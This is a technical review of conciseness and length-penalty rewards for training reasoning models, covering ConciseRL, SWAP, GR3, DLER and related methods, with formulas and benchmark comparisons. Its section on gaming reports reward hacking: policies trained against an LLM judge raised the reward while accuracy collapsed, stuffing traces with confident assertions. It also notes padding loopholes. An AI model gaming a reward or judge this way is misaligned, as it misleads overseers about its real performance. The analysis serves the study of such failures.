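The ablation doesn't include a variant that replaces the judge's score with a token count while keeping the gate, the fading and the difficulty term. Without that run, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from judging conciseness and how much from the rest of the formula.

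### ConciseRL

The judge in ConciseRL scores reasoning traces using a prompt with three bands. Traces that are brief but show their logical steps clearly get 8–10, those with minor redundancy get 5–7, and those that are wordy, repetitive, vague or too brief get 1–4. The prompt also instructs the judge to ignore correctness and, to guard against length collapse, not to reward a trace that only states the answer.

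Dumitru and colleagues define two rewards, where C is the judge's score divided by 10:

- conciseness alone: reward = C
- with an accuracy gate: reward = C if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The paper calls the gated version ConciseRL and the other version Separated. It describes Separated inconsistently, in one place as rewarding conciseness alone and in another as also rewarding accuracy.

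For each problem, the model writes eight traces, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. The advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, so a small difference in conciseness has a small effect, unlike in the GRPO example.

The gated reward gives conciseness a lot of weight. A policy that is right half the time with traces scored 8 receives an average reward of 0.40, while one that is right 75% of the time with traces scored 5 receives only 0.375. The scale determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for a higher conciseness score, although Dumitru and colleagues describe the reward as free of hyperparameters.

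They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Token reductions below are relative to that model before this training. The last two rows show an earlier method, Efficient Reasoning, which applies an adjustable penalty to token counts.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | TheoremQA accuracy | TheoremQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
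| None | 71.4% | 10,442 | 26.3% | 19,251 |
| ConciseRL, gated | 78.0% | 3,221 | 32.5% | 4,034 |
| ConciseRL, Separated | 68.6% | 1,703 | 28.5% | 1,534 |
| Token penalty, strength 0.2 | 79.6% | 3,428 | 34.9% | 8,029 |
| Token penalty, strength 0.6 | 64.4% | 2,735 | 34.3% | 4,533 |

The Separated version produced the paper's largest reductions in length. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, it cut token use by a factor of 12.5 and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. On the easiest level of MATH500, it cut the average response from 3,686 tokens to 118, a factor of 31. Accuracy rose by 7 points, which appears to be three problems out of 43.

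On the hardest level, the gated version gained 7.5 points and halved the number of tokens. The Separated version cut tokens by a factor of 3.6 but lost 2.2 points. The abstract reports the 7.5-point gain and the 3.6-fold reduction together, although they come from different versions.

Across five benchmarks, gated ConciseRL and a token penalty of strength 0.2 both averaged 49.3% accuracy, with traces at 34% and 44% of the original length, respectively. On the hardest MATH500 problems, a penalty of strength 0.1 scored 62.7% with 9,005 tokens, while ConciseRL scored 57.5% with 8,029. A penalty of strength 0.9 cut average accuracy to 23.2%, so the main advantage of ConciseRL's judge may be that the trainer doesn't have to search for a good penalty strength.

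Some of the gain over the original model may not come from conciseness. Training on mathematics can raise accuracy by itself, and shorter traces are less likely to hit a length limit before reaching an answer. When the method started from a different model, STILL-3-1.5B-preview, average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 46.7% as traces shrank to about a quarter of their original length.

### Changing the judge

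Dumitru and colleagues repeated the gated training with five judges. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Judge | Accuracy | Length relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.7% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.3% | 95% |

GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest of the three GPT judges, gave high scores early in training, but training with it hardly shortened the traces and nearly doubled their length on grade-school problems. The researchers attribute this to noisy scores. GPT-4.1 mini was stricter at first, yet the policy trained with it ended with the highest reward of the three. The final length ranged from 12% to 95% depending only on the judge, so choosing a judge has much the same effect as choosing a penalty strength, but a trainer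 can't easily predict the result.

### Penalising low-value steps

A single score for a whole trace doesn't show which part is redundant. Two methods use the known correct answer to find that part, without a separate judge.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SWAP, which splits a reasoning trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, it measures the log-probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. A step that raises this average has contributed to the answer. Only 4% of the steps examined raised it by more than 0.5.

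The method then compares the trace's length L with the median length M of the correct responses to the same problem. A longer trace receives a total penalty of

P = (L − M) / M

SWAP divides the penalty P among the steps in proportion to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose a correct trace has 1,400 tokens in four steps and the median is 1,000, so P is 0.4. If the steps' gains are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, and τ is 1, their penalties are 0.05, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.13. An equal division would give each step 0.1.

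Each step's reward is its progress minus its penalty, where only an increase above the highest previous log-probability counts as progress. In the example, the rewards are 0.95, −0.13, 0.42 and −0.13. SWAP credits each token with the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a step that makes no progress can still receive credit for setting up a later breakthrough. Before normalisation, the second step's tokens would receive −0.13 + 0.42 − 0.13, or about +0.15. The last step makes no progress and has no steps after it, so its tokens receive only its penalty. These signals apply only to correct traces and supplement the usual GRPO advantage.

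On the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy over five math benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, and mean length fell from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, and its traces became half as long.

In the ablation, spreading the length penalty evenly across steps gave 53.4% average accuracy with 4,676 tokens. Directing it at low-value steps gave the same accuracy with a quarter fewer tokens. Step rewards without any length penalty gave 52.5% with 5,726 tokens, and a single length penalty for the whole trace without step rewards gave only 48.6%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from rewarding progress, while the unequal penalty mainly reduces length. Weighting the step rewards more heavily lowered accuracy, especially on the hardest problems.

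### Penalising text after the answer

Reasoning models often find the answer and then continue to check it. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, penalise that part of the trace:

penalty = tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens

The trainer subtracts the penalty from the correctness reward only if the final answer is correct. A 1,000-token trace that first states the correct answer after 600 tokens loses 0.4. If the model first states a wrong answer and then corrects it, the correction does not add to the penalty. The penalty equals one minus outcome efficiency, a measure that Zhu and Li (2025) describe in their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*.

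A model's first answer may be wrong, so whether to check it depends on how the chance of fixing an error compares with the penalty for added length. Suppose a check takes up 20% of the trace and repairs half of the wrong answers. If the first answer is right 60% of the time, checking lowers the average reward by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and raises it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, for a net gain. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, checking loses 0.18 and gains 0.05. The reward then favours dropping the check, even though this lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%.

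Before applying a penalty for verbosity, researchers fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct responses. Across seven benchmarks that included science, code and long documents, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0% as its token use fell from 8,298 to 6,344. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.1% as its token use fell from 7,294 to 4,280. Token use fell least, by 11–12%, on code and long documents, which were unlike the training problems.

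In one example, Qwen3-8B found the answer to a lottery problem and then checked it seven times. One check used a different method, which is more informative than repeating the same calculation. Rakotonirina and colleagues observed fewer such checks after training and warn that the reduction may affect performance.

The formula also has a loophole, because padding before the answer makes the text after it a smaller share of the total. Adding 1,000 useless tokens to the beginning of the 1,000-token trace would lower its penalty from 0.4 to 0.2. Training doesn't seem to have produced such padding. On the AIME competitions, the trained models did better than a baseline that cut the original traces at the first correct answer, which suggests that training also shortened the reasoning before that answer.

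### Comparing responses in pairs

The same paper tests a pairwise reward called TWYN, short for Think When You Need. It compares responses to the same problem, gives shorter correct responses higher rewards, and gives all incorrect ones the same low reward. The trainer therefore doesn't have to set a target length.

To compare methods, Rakotonirina and colleagues used a score that averages accuracy under a range of token limits, so a model scores higher if it answers correctly in fewer tokens. On Qwen3-8B, TWYN scored 74.0, compared with 71.6 for the original model and 75.5 for the penalty on text after the answer.

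TWYN compares token counts, so it doesn't distinguish a redundant check from a necessary step. A judge could instead compress two correct responses and prefer the one that shrinks less. Ghafari and colleagues found this more reliable than asking the judge to choose directly.

### Cost, length bias and gaming

A judge must read many long traces during training. Dumitru and colleagues report that the gated version cost less than $9 per run, because it never sends wrong traces to the judge. That figure is for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and they couldn't afford larger judges. A small judge such as Wang and colleagues' avoids per-call fees but needs training data. SWAP replaces the judge with up to 25 probability calculations per trace, and Amazon's method needs little more than a text search. None of this scoring continues after training.

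A judge may simply be measuring length, and this is harder to rule out. The prompt used to label Wang and colleagues' data lists token use as a criterion. Dumitru and colleagues argue that their score does not just measure length. The average score from GPT-4.1 mini rose from 4.5 to 7.1 under conciseness training, but only from 4.75 to 5.5 under a token penalty that roughly halved the length of the traces. However, the traces from conciseness training were also much shorter, so length could explain the gap. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the training reward, so a rise in its scores was to be expected. A better test would give the judge pairs of texts of equal length, one with padding and the other with useful steps.

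A policy can also learn to raise the judge's score without improving. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained models using a judge's answers to questions such as "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. On grade-school math, this at first worked almost as well as rewarding matches with the true answers. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the traces filled with repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the judge the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, but averaging four judges did not.

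An accuracy gate prevents this particular failure because a program checks the answer, but a policy could still raise the conciseness score of correct traces by dropping connecting words, using undefined symbols or skipping steps that a reader needs. The labelling prompt for the Conciseness Reward Model encourages some of this by favouring notation over words. In an illustration from *ConciseRL*, the highest-scoring trace begins "Pond surface frozen, insects scarce", which is clear but already omits words such as "is" and "are".

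ConciseRL's prompt includes a rule against overly brief traces, which offers some protection. Dumitru and colleagues show sample traces that remain readable, although they chose problems that every compared method had solved. They acknowledge that rewarding conciseness could suppress relevant steps. True answers for 1% of problems can anchor a judge of correctness. A small set of human ratings would be the equivalent for conciseness, but none of these studies tested that.

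### Rubric items for visible answers

Dense text does little harm in a trace that nobody reads, but readers have to understand the visible answer. There is little evidence on using conciseness rewards for visible answers. The four methods above were developed on math problems with known answers, and Rakotonirina and colleagues state that theirs can't be applied to open-ended tasks. One of their variants does change the visible answer by training the model to omit the summary after its trace and give only the final result, which they admit may reduce readability. Crome edits visible answers for conciseness, among other qualities, but its tests didn't isolate the effect of the conciseness edits.

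ConciseRL's judge would also need more information. It receives only the trace, which doesn't show whether an answer repeats the user's question or whether the user is a beginner.

A rubric is one way to supply that information. It lists criteria with points, and a judge checks each one separately. For the question about undoing a Git commit, a trainer might write:

| Item | Points for a beginner | Points for an expert |
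|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct command | 4 | 4 |
| Explains what a commit is | 1 | −1 |
| Warns against `--hard` | 3 | 0 |
| Restates the question | −1 | −1 |
| Offers further help | −1 | −1 |

For a beginner, the elaborated version scores 8 points, the padded one 6, the one without the warning 5 and the bare command 4. For an expert, the totals are 3, 1, 3 and 4, in the same order. Both sets of totals match the earlier rankings, and a penalty based on length alone could not match both.

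The rubric still needs to make credit depend on the command being correct. Otherwise, an answer with the wrong command but a good definition and warning would score 4 for a beginner, the same as the correct command alone. The rubric also misses any padding that its author didn't anticipate. A general item such as "contains nothing this reader doesn't need" would cover more cases, but it leaves the whole decision to the judge.

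Rentschler and Roberts's method can combine such items, and they use it to ask the judge about both correctness and conciseness. Their reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the judge's probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judge assigns an answer almost no probability of being correct, the answer scores very low however concise it is. This acts as a soft gate on correctness where no program can check the answer, but it is only as reliable as the judge's estimate of correctness.

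## Putting a length penalty into the reinforcement learning reward

To apply a length penalty, the trainer counts the tokens in a response and lowers its reward as the count rises. This needs no judge and almost no compute, but only the rest of the reward can protect useful text. How well it does so depends on what the trainer measures length against, which responses lose reward, and how the penalty combines with the quality score.

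The plain additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ for each token:

reward = quality − λ × length

Quality is 1 or 0 when a program checks the answer, and a reward model's score otherwise. Most of the results below come from math problems with program-checked answers and concern reasoning traces, while the results for chat models concern visible answers.

### What to measure length against

The plain penalty subtracts the same amount of reward per token on every problem. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the penalty's effect depends on how much their lengths differ. If λ is 0.0001, attempts of 6,000 and 10,000 tokens at a hard problem differ by 0.4 in reward, while attempts of 300 and 500 tokens at an easy one differ by only 0.02. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on hard problems, where the model is most likely to need long reasoning.

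A fixed limit leaves shorter responses alone. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, uses a limit T with a buffer of C tokens below it. As Li and colleagues restate the rule, the trainer subtracts a multiple of this penalty:

- 0 if length ≤ T − C
- (length − T + C) / C if length is between T − C and T
- 1 if length > T

With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, a response of 9,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.5. An even simpler method is truncation, where the trainer stops a response at the limit and gives it a reward of zero if it hasn't finished.

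A single length limit has to suit both easy and hard problems. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried truncating responses at 16,000 tokens, the maximum in their experiments, and at 8,000, the average length on their training problems. In the NVIDIA paper *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried a limit that depends on difficulty. After training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, they trained it further with a limit of 2,000 on problems it usually solved. Average length fell by another 10%, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

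A trainer can also compare each response with others to the same problem, so that the standard adjusts to difficulty. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, uses the shortest and longest responses in the group. In Li and colleagues' restatement, the trainer first computes

s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets a multiple of s added to its reward, so the shortest correct response gains half a unit and the longest loses half a unit. A wrong response gets the same multiple of s or 0, whichever is lower, so a short wrong response gains nothing.

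GR3, the method from Li and colleagues' paper, divides each response's length by the group's mean length. Dividing by the shortest correct response would be stricter, but one lucky guess can distort that ratio. Suppose four correct responses have 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and a fifth guesses the right answer in 150. The guess changes a 1,000-token response from 1.1 times the length of the shortest correct one to 6.7 times, while its ratio to the mean rises only from 1.0 to 1.2.

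A group-relative length penalty continues to favour shorter responses however short they already are, because a group always has some responses longer than its average unless all lengths are equal. A fixed limit has no further effect once every response is under it. With a group-relative penalty, something else in the reward has to stop length collapse.

### What happens when wrong answers pay for length

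Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tested the plain additive penalty by applying it to every response, right or wrong. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on grade-school math, then trained it with a penalty of 0.005 per token.

| Training steps | GSM8K accuracy | Mean tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
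| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The last column is the mean reward, which is the accuracy minus 0.005 times the mean length. It rises throughout, so training successfully increased the reward, and the problem was the reward itself. The penalty was also strong. At the start, it took 0.39 points from an average response, when a correct answer added only 1. A weaker penalty would have given the model less incentive to sacrifice accuracy for shorter responses, so this run doesn't show that every ungated penalty fails.

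Gating removes one part of this incentive, because cutting a wrong answer short no longer raises its reward. Xie and colleagues used a gated penalty to train their own method, which replaces some of the reasoning with compressed vectors. The reward was 1 − 0.01 × tokens for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. During this training, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.7% to 46.5%, and the written reasoning grew slightly, from 30.5 to 32.1 tokens. The two runs aren't a controlled comparison, since this model's reasoning was already short when training began.

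Even a gated penalty can rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the penalty has no upper bound. Under that formula, this happens to any correct trace longer than 100 tokens, because its reward is negative.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, prevent this by bounding the penalty:

reward = correct × [1 − α × σ((length − m) / d)]

Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the problem, and σ, the same S-shaped function as in DPO, lies between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, every correct response gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

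Suppose two correct attempts have 400 and 200 tokens, and α is 0.2. Their mean length is 300 and the standard deviation is 100, so the reward is 1 − 0.2 × σ(1) = 0.854 for the long attempt and 1 − 0.2 × σ(−1) = 0.946 for the short one. The reward is 0 for wrong attempts of any length.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested gating directly in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Every run gave short correct responses a bonus of up to 0.3, and some runs also applied a length term, weighted by β, to wrong responses. The table gives results on MATH-500.

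| Run | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correct responses only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Correct responses only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Wrong responses too, β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Wrong responses too, β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| Wrong responses too, β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a term for wrong responses collapsed, but so did one of the two gated runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that gating is necessary but not sufficient, and they add a penalty whose strength changes during training. Five runs are limited evidence that gating is necessary. Their printed formula, −β × (1 − length/L), where L is the maximum length, also gives a long wrong response a higher reward than a short one, while their text describes a penalty on long wrong responses. If the code follows the formula, a penalty on long wrong responses can't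 explain the collapses.

### How GRPO magnifies small penalties

Their explanation for the collapses involves the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage. If a group has two wrong attempts of different lengths, their rewards differ only in the length term, and their advantages are +1 and −1 whether β is 0.1 or 0.01. A tiny penalty therefore has the same effect as a large one in groups where every attempt fails. Kimi k1.5's rule can have the same problem, because it also lowers the reward of long wrong attempts. For example, four wrong attempts of 400, 200, 100 and 20 tokens have length terms of −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the longest an advantage of −1.73.

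Dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage. In the groups of 16 that Lee and colleagues use, it can't reach 4, so they are wrong to claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. But a difference of a few tokens can still produce a full-sized advantage.

As with the Conciseness Reward Model's score, the same thing happens when every attempt is correct, and a gate doesn't prevent it. Arora and Zanette pointed this out when they introduced their method. In the example with two correct attempts, suppose there were no wrong ones. The rewards are 0.854 and 0.946 with α = 0.2, and 0.985 and 0.995 with α = 0.02. GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the size of α no longer matters. Arora and Zanette therefore compute advantages as ConciseRL does, without the division. That gives advantages of about ±0.09 and ±0.009, in proportion to α. When they restored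 the division as a test, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply.

Other methods vary the length penalty by difficulty or protect correct responses from it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one of each. ALP sets the penalty for each problem based on the share of correct attempts. DRPO gives short correct responses more weight, but keeps the learning signal positive for every correct response, whatever its length. Like ALP, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) aims for brevity on simple questions and accuracy on difficult ones.

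### Combining the penalty with a graded score

A gate needs a clear line between correct and wrong. A reward model gives graded scores to visible answers, so there is no such line, and the trainer has to decide how much quality to give up for how much brevity. GR3 multiplies the two:

reward = quality × 1 / (1 + α × length / group mean length)

The table compares four answers to one chat prompt. The best is long, the second is half its length and nearly as good, the third is mediocre, and the last is almost empty. The additive column shows each answer's reward after subtracting 0.2 per 100 tokens.

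| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Additive | GR3, α = 1/3 | GR3, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.8 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Almost empty | 0.2 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Group mean | 0.60 | 180 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Under the additive penalty, the almost empty answer gets a higher reward than the best one. GRPO gives the best answer an advantage of −1.19 and the almost empty one −0.68, so training pushes hardest against the answer the reward model scored highest. A smaller λ would fix the ranking in this group, but under any additive penalty a response can still gain reward by being short, whatever its quality. Li and colleagues trained with several values of λ, and each time length fell quickly and the quality score fell with it.

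With GR3 and α = 1/3, the second answer ranks first with an advantage of +1.05, followed by the best answer with +0.60. The almost empty answer has an advantage of −1.60. GR3 multiplies quality by a length factor that is never above 1, so an answer with a quality of 0.2 can't get a reward above 0.2, however short it is.

A trainer could instead gate the additive penalty by score, for example by penalizing only answers that score above 0.7. In the example, the best two answers would still fall to 0.10 and 0.40, while the mediocre one would keep its 0.5, the highest reward in the group. Li and colleagues tried several such thresholds in chat training. Every threshold gave a lower quality score than plain GRPO and made the answers shorter than the starting model's. They also show that multiplying and gating are equivalent when quality can only be 0 or 1, so any advantage of GR3 over other gated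 methods in mathematics must come from its other features.

The multiplication works only if quality is never negative, but raw reward model scores are often negative. With α = 1/3, two answers that both score −2 would end at −1.50 if the answer is of average length and −1.15 if it is 2.2 times that length, so the longer answer would get the higher reward. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the difference through σ, which puts every quality between 0 and 1. They give training stability as the reason for this step, but it also ensures that GR3 penalizes length instead of rewarding it.

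### Calibrating α

In the last column of the table, where α = 1, the best answer's reward is just below the group mean, which gives it an advantage of −0.15. The length penalty is now large enough that training makes the best answer slightly less likely.

Li and colleagues looked for the largest α that avoids this. Ideally, every response with the top quality score would keep a positive advantage, but they show that no α can guarantee it. If every attempt is correct and their lengths differ, the longest one falls below the group mean however small the penalty is. With one wrong attempt among 16, a very small penalty no longer has this effect, but α = 0.33 still puts correct responses more than about 1.3 times the average length below the mean. They settled for a weaker condition, which protects an imaginary response with the group's highest quality and its average length:

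highest quality / (1 + α) ≥ mean reward in the group

At the start of training, they measured how often groups met this condition at various values of α and chose the largest value at which at least about 99.9% did. They also dropped groups in which every response had the top score, because such groups fail the condition unless all their responses are the same length.

The condition can pass in a group where the best answer loses. In the four-answer example with α = 1, the left side is 0.45 and the mean is 0.29, so the condition passes. It still passes with α = 10, where the four rewards are 0.04, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 and the almost empty answer wins. This happens because the condition assumes that the best answer is of average length, while the best answer in this group is more than twice that long. The safeguard therefore works worst where the best responses are also unusually long. Requiring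 nearly all groups to pass partly offsets this, since groups with many top scores fail at a much lower α.

For mathematics, the procedure gave α = 0.33. The table shows what other values did to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
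| GR3, α = 1 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |
| GR3, α = 0.5 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| GR3, α = 0.2 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| GR3, α = 0.1 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |

The calibrated value worked best, and weaker penalties used more tokens without raising accuracy. At α = 1, traces on MATH500 shrank to 848 tokens, and accuracy on that benchmark ended slightly below the starting model's. The model still improved on AIME 2024, but only by about a third as much as with α = 0.33.

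For chat, the researchers used a value 250 times smaller, 0.00133. In the four-answer example, that would leave the rewards almost unchanged, at about 0.897, 0.799, 0.500 and 0.200. A penalty this weak can change the ranking only when two answers have nearly equal quality. Such near-ties probably become common late in training, when many answers score close to 1, and GRPO's division then magnifies the small reward differences caused by length. This would explain why answers in the chat runs grew at first and became shorter once the quality score levelled off.

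The small value of α also helps preserve helpful detail. Suppose a warning makes an answer of average length 10% longer. With α = 0.33, the version with the warning earns the higher reward only if its quality score is about 2.5% higher, for example 0.82 instead of 0.80. With α = 0.00133, a rise from 0.80 to 0.8002 is enough. But if the reward model gives both versions the same quality score, the shorter one earns the higher reward at any positive α.

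### How well GR3 worked

Plain GRPO had doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the GR3 run avoided this. The full results for visible answers are:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
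| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto at almost constant length, so longer answers can't explain the gain, even though the scores aren't corrected for length. The smaller model's answers grew by about a fifth. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and neither measures whether an answer kept the details its reader needed.

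With GR3, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on code than with plain GRPO (41.6 against 42.4 on LiveCodeBench) but used about a third fewer tokens. It scored higher than with plain GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that shortening a trace concentrates the reward on the steps that matter instead of spreading it over many tokens that contribute little. They support this with sample traces but did not test it separately.

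GR3 drops the groups of responses to problems that the model always solves, so it puts no direct pressure on length for those problems. Wan and colleagues found that traces on such problems grow during ordinary RLVR. GR3 still made traces much shorter on MATH500, where the model solved most problems, so brevity learned on harder problems seems to carry over to easier ones.

### Two accounts of Arora and Zanette's method

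Arora and Zanette report favourable results from training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for only 100 steps. With α = 0.1, traces on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, traces on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens and accuracy fell by 2%. The savings were larger on easier problems. Compared with the same training at α = 0, the 0.2 penalty cut tokens by 77% on grade-school problems and by 22% on AIME. The strongest setting they tried, 0.4, shortened the traces so quickly that accuracy fell more. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solutions worked worse than cutting its traces off at a length limit.

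Li and colleagues reran the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and got very different results. All the rows below show results after 800 steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
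| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The model trained with the length penalty became less accurate on the easier problems but not on the hard ones. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

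Li and colleagues blame the division by d, the standard deviation of the lengths. On an easy problem, the correct responses have similar lengths, so d is small and a response a few tokens above the average gets a large penalty. On a hard problem, lengths vary widely and the same number of extra tokens adds little penalty. GR3 divides by the mean length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when the lengths are similar.

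This is a real weakness in the formula, but the rerun didn't match the original training setup. Li and colleagues say they used the standard GRPO advantage in all their experiments, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step Arora and Zanette had warned against. The table supports that warning. A twentyfold difference in α left the length on MATH500 almost unchanged, at 1,349 and 1,265 tokens, as one would expect if GRPO had cancelled α on easy problems. The rerun also lasted eight times as long as the original training.

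*ConciseRL*, by Dumitru and colleagues, appears to use this method as its "Efficient Reasoning" baseline, which provides a third measurement. At a penalty strength of 0.2, the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 with a third of the tokens. The collapse in the rerun therefore probably comes from combining the penalty with GRPO's normalisation over a long run, rather than from gating or the penalty alone.

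Li and colleagues also tried Kimi k1.5's length penalty, but left out the results because training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the missing gate, and the same objection about normalisation could apply.

### Whether truncation is enough

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that researchers have been improving the wrong thing. In their view, penalties cost accuracy because of faults in the optimisation, and once a trainer repairs those, truncation works as well as any elaborate formula. Their recipe, DLER, gives zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens and makes three repairs to GRPO:

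1. It still subtracts the mean reward of the group, but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch. Truncation makes rewards noisy, and the division within each group magnifies the noise. On AIME 2024, this change alone raised accuracy by about 3% at a similar length.
2. It lets a single update raise a token's probability further. GRPO ignores a token once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio. Only about 1% of tokens reached this limit, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which the model starts a new line of reasoning.
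3. It drops problems on which all 16 attempts earn 0 or all earn 1, and draws others in their place. At the start, nearly half the problems had only zeros, mostly because every attempt ran over the limit. Later, about 40% had only ones. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit allowed 4,000.

With all three repairs, length fell steeply, then rose as the model learned to use its allowed tokens. Wrong attempts shrank the most. On AIME 2024, they fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, while correct ones fell from 245 to 108.

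The researchers then kept the repairs and replaced truncation with other penalties, including a cosine function of length and two published methods, L1-Max and Laser. Some gave longer responses with higher accuracy and others gave shorter responses with lower accuracy, but none beat truncation on both length and accuracy. Laser did better with the repairs than in its original version. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, since the model never has to finish a response that runs over the limit.

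The unrepaired truncation runs in the previous table are consistent with this argument. With ordinary GRPO, a 4,000-token limit lowered the smaller model's AIME score by 8.5 points. The two teams disagree mainly about the larger model, where they tested the same published DLER model and got different results. In the table, MATH refers to each team's version of that benchmark.

| 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH | Tokens |
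|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by Liu, Dong and colleagues: | | | | |
| Original | 55.4% | 13,241 | 93.6% | 3,999 |
| DLER | 55.6% | 3,230 | 94.2% | 1,634 |
| Measured by Li and colleagues: | | | | |
| Original | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

The two teams' scores for the original model differ by 3 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems. This difference is as large as the loss that Li and colleagues found for DLER, so it is uncertain whether truncation reduced this model's accuracy. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both teams found that DLER raised accuracy. But a model that only keeps its original score lacks the improvement that reinforcement learning could have brought. GR3 gained almost 8 points on AIME, with traces more than twice as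 long as DLER's.

These figures don't show which method is better, because they compare the methods at different lengths. Running DLER with a limit of 8,000 tokens or more would test whether it can reach GR3's accuracy at GR3's length. GR3 also uses part of DLER's third repair, dropping groups in which every response has the top score, so some of GR3's success may come from that rather than from its formula.

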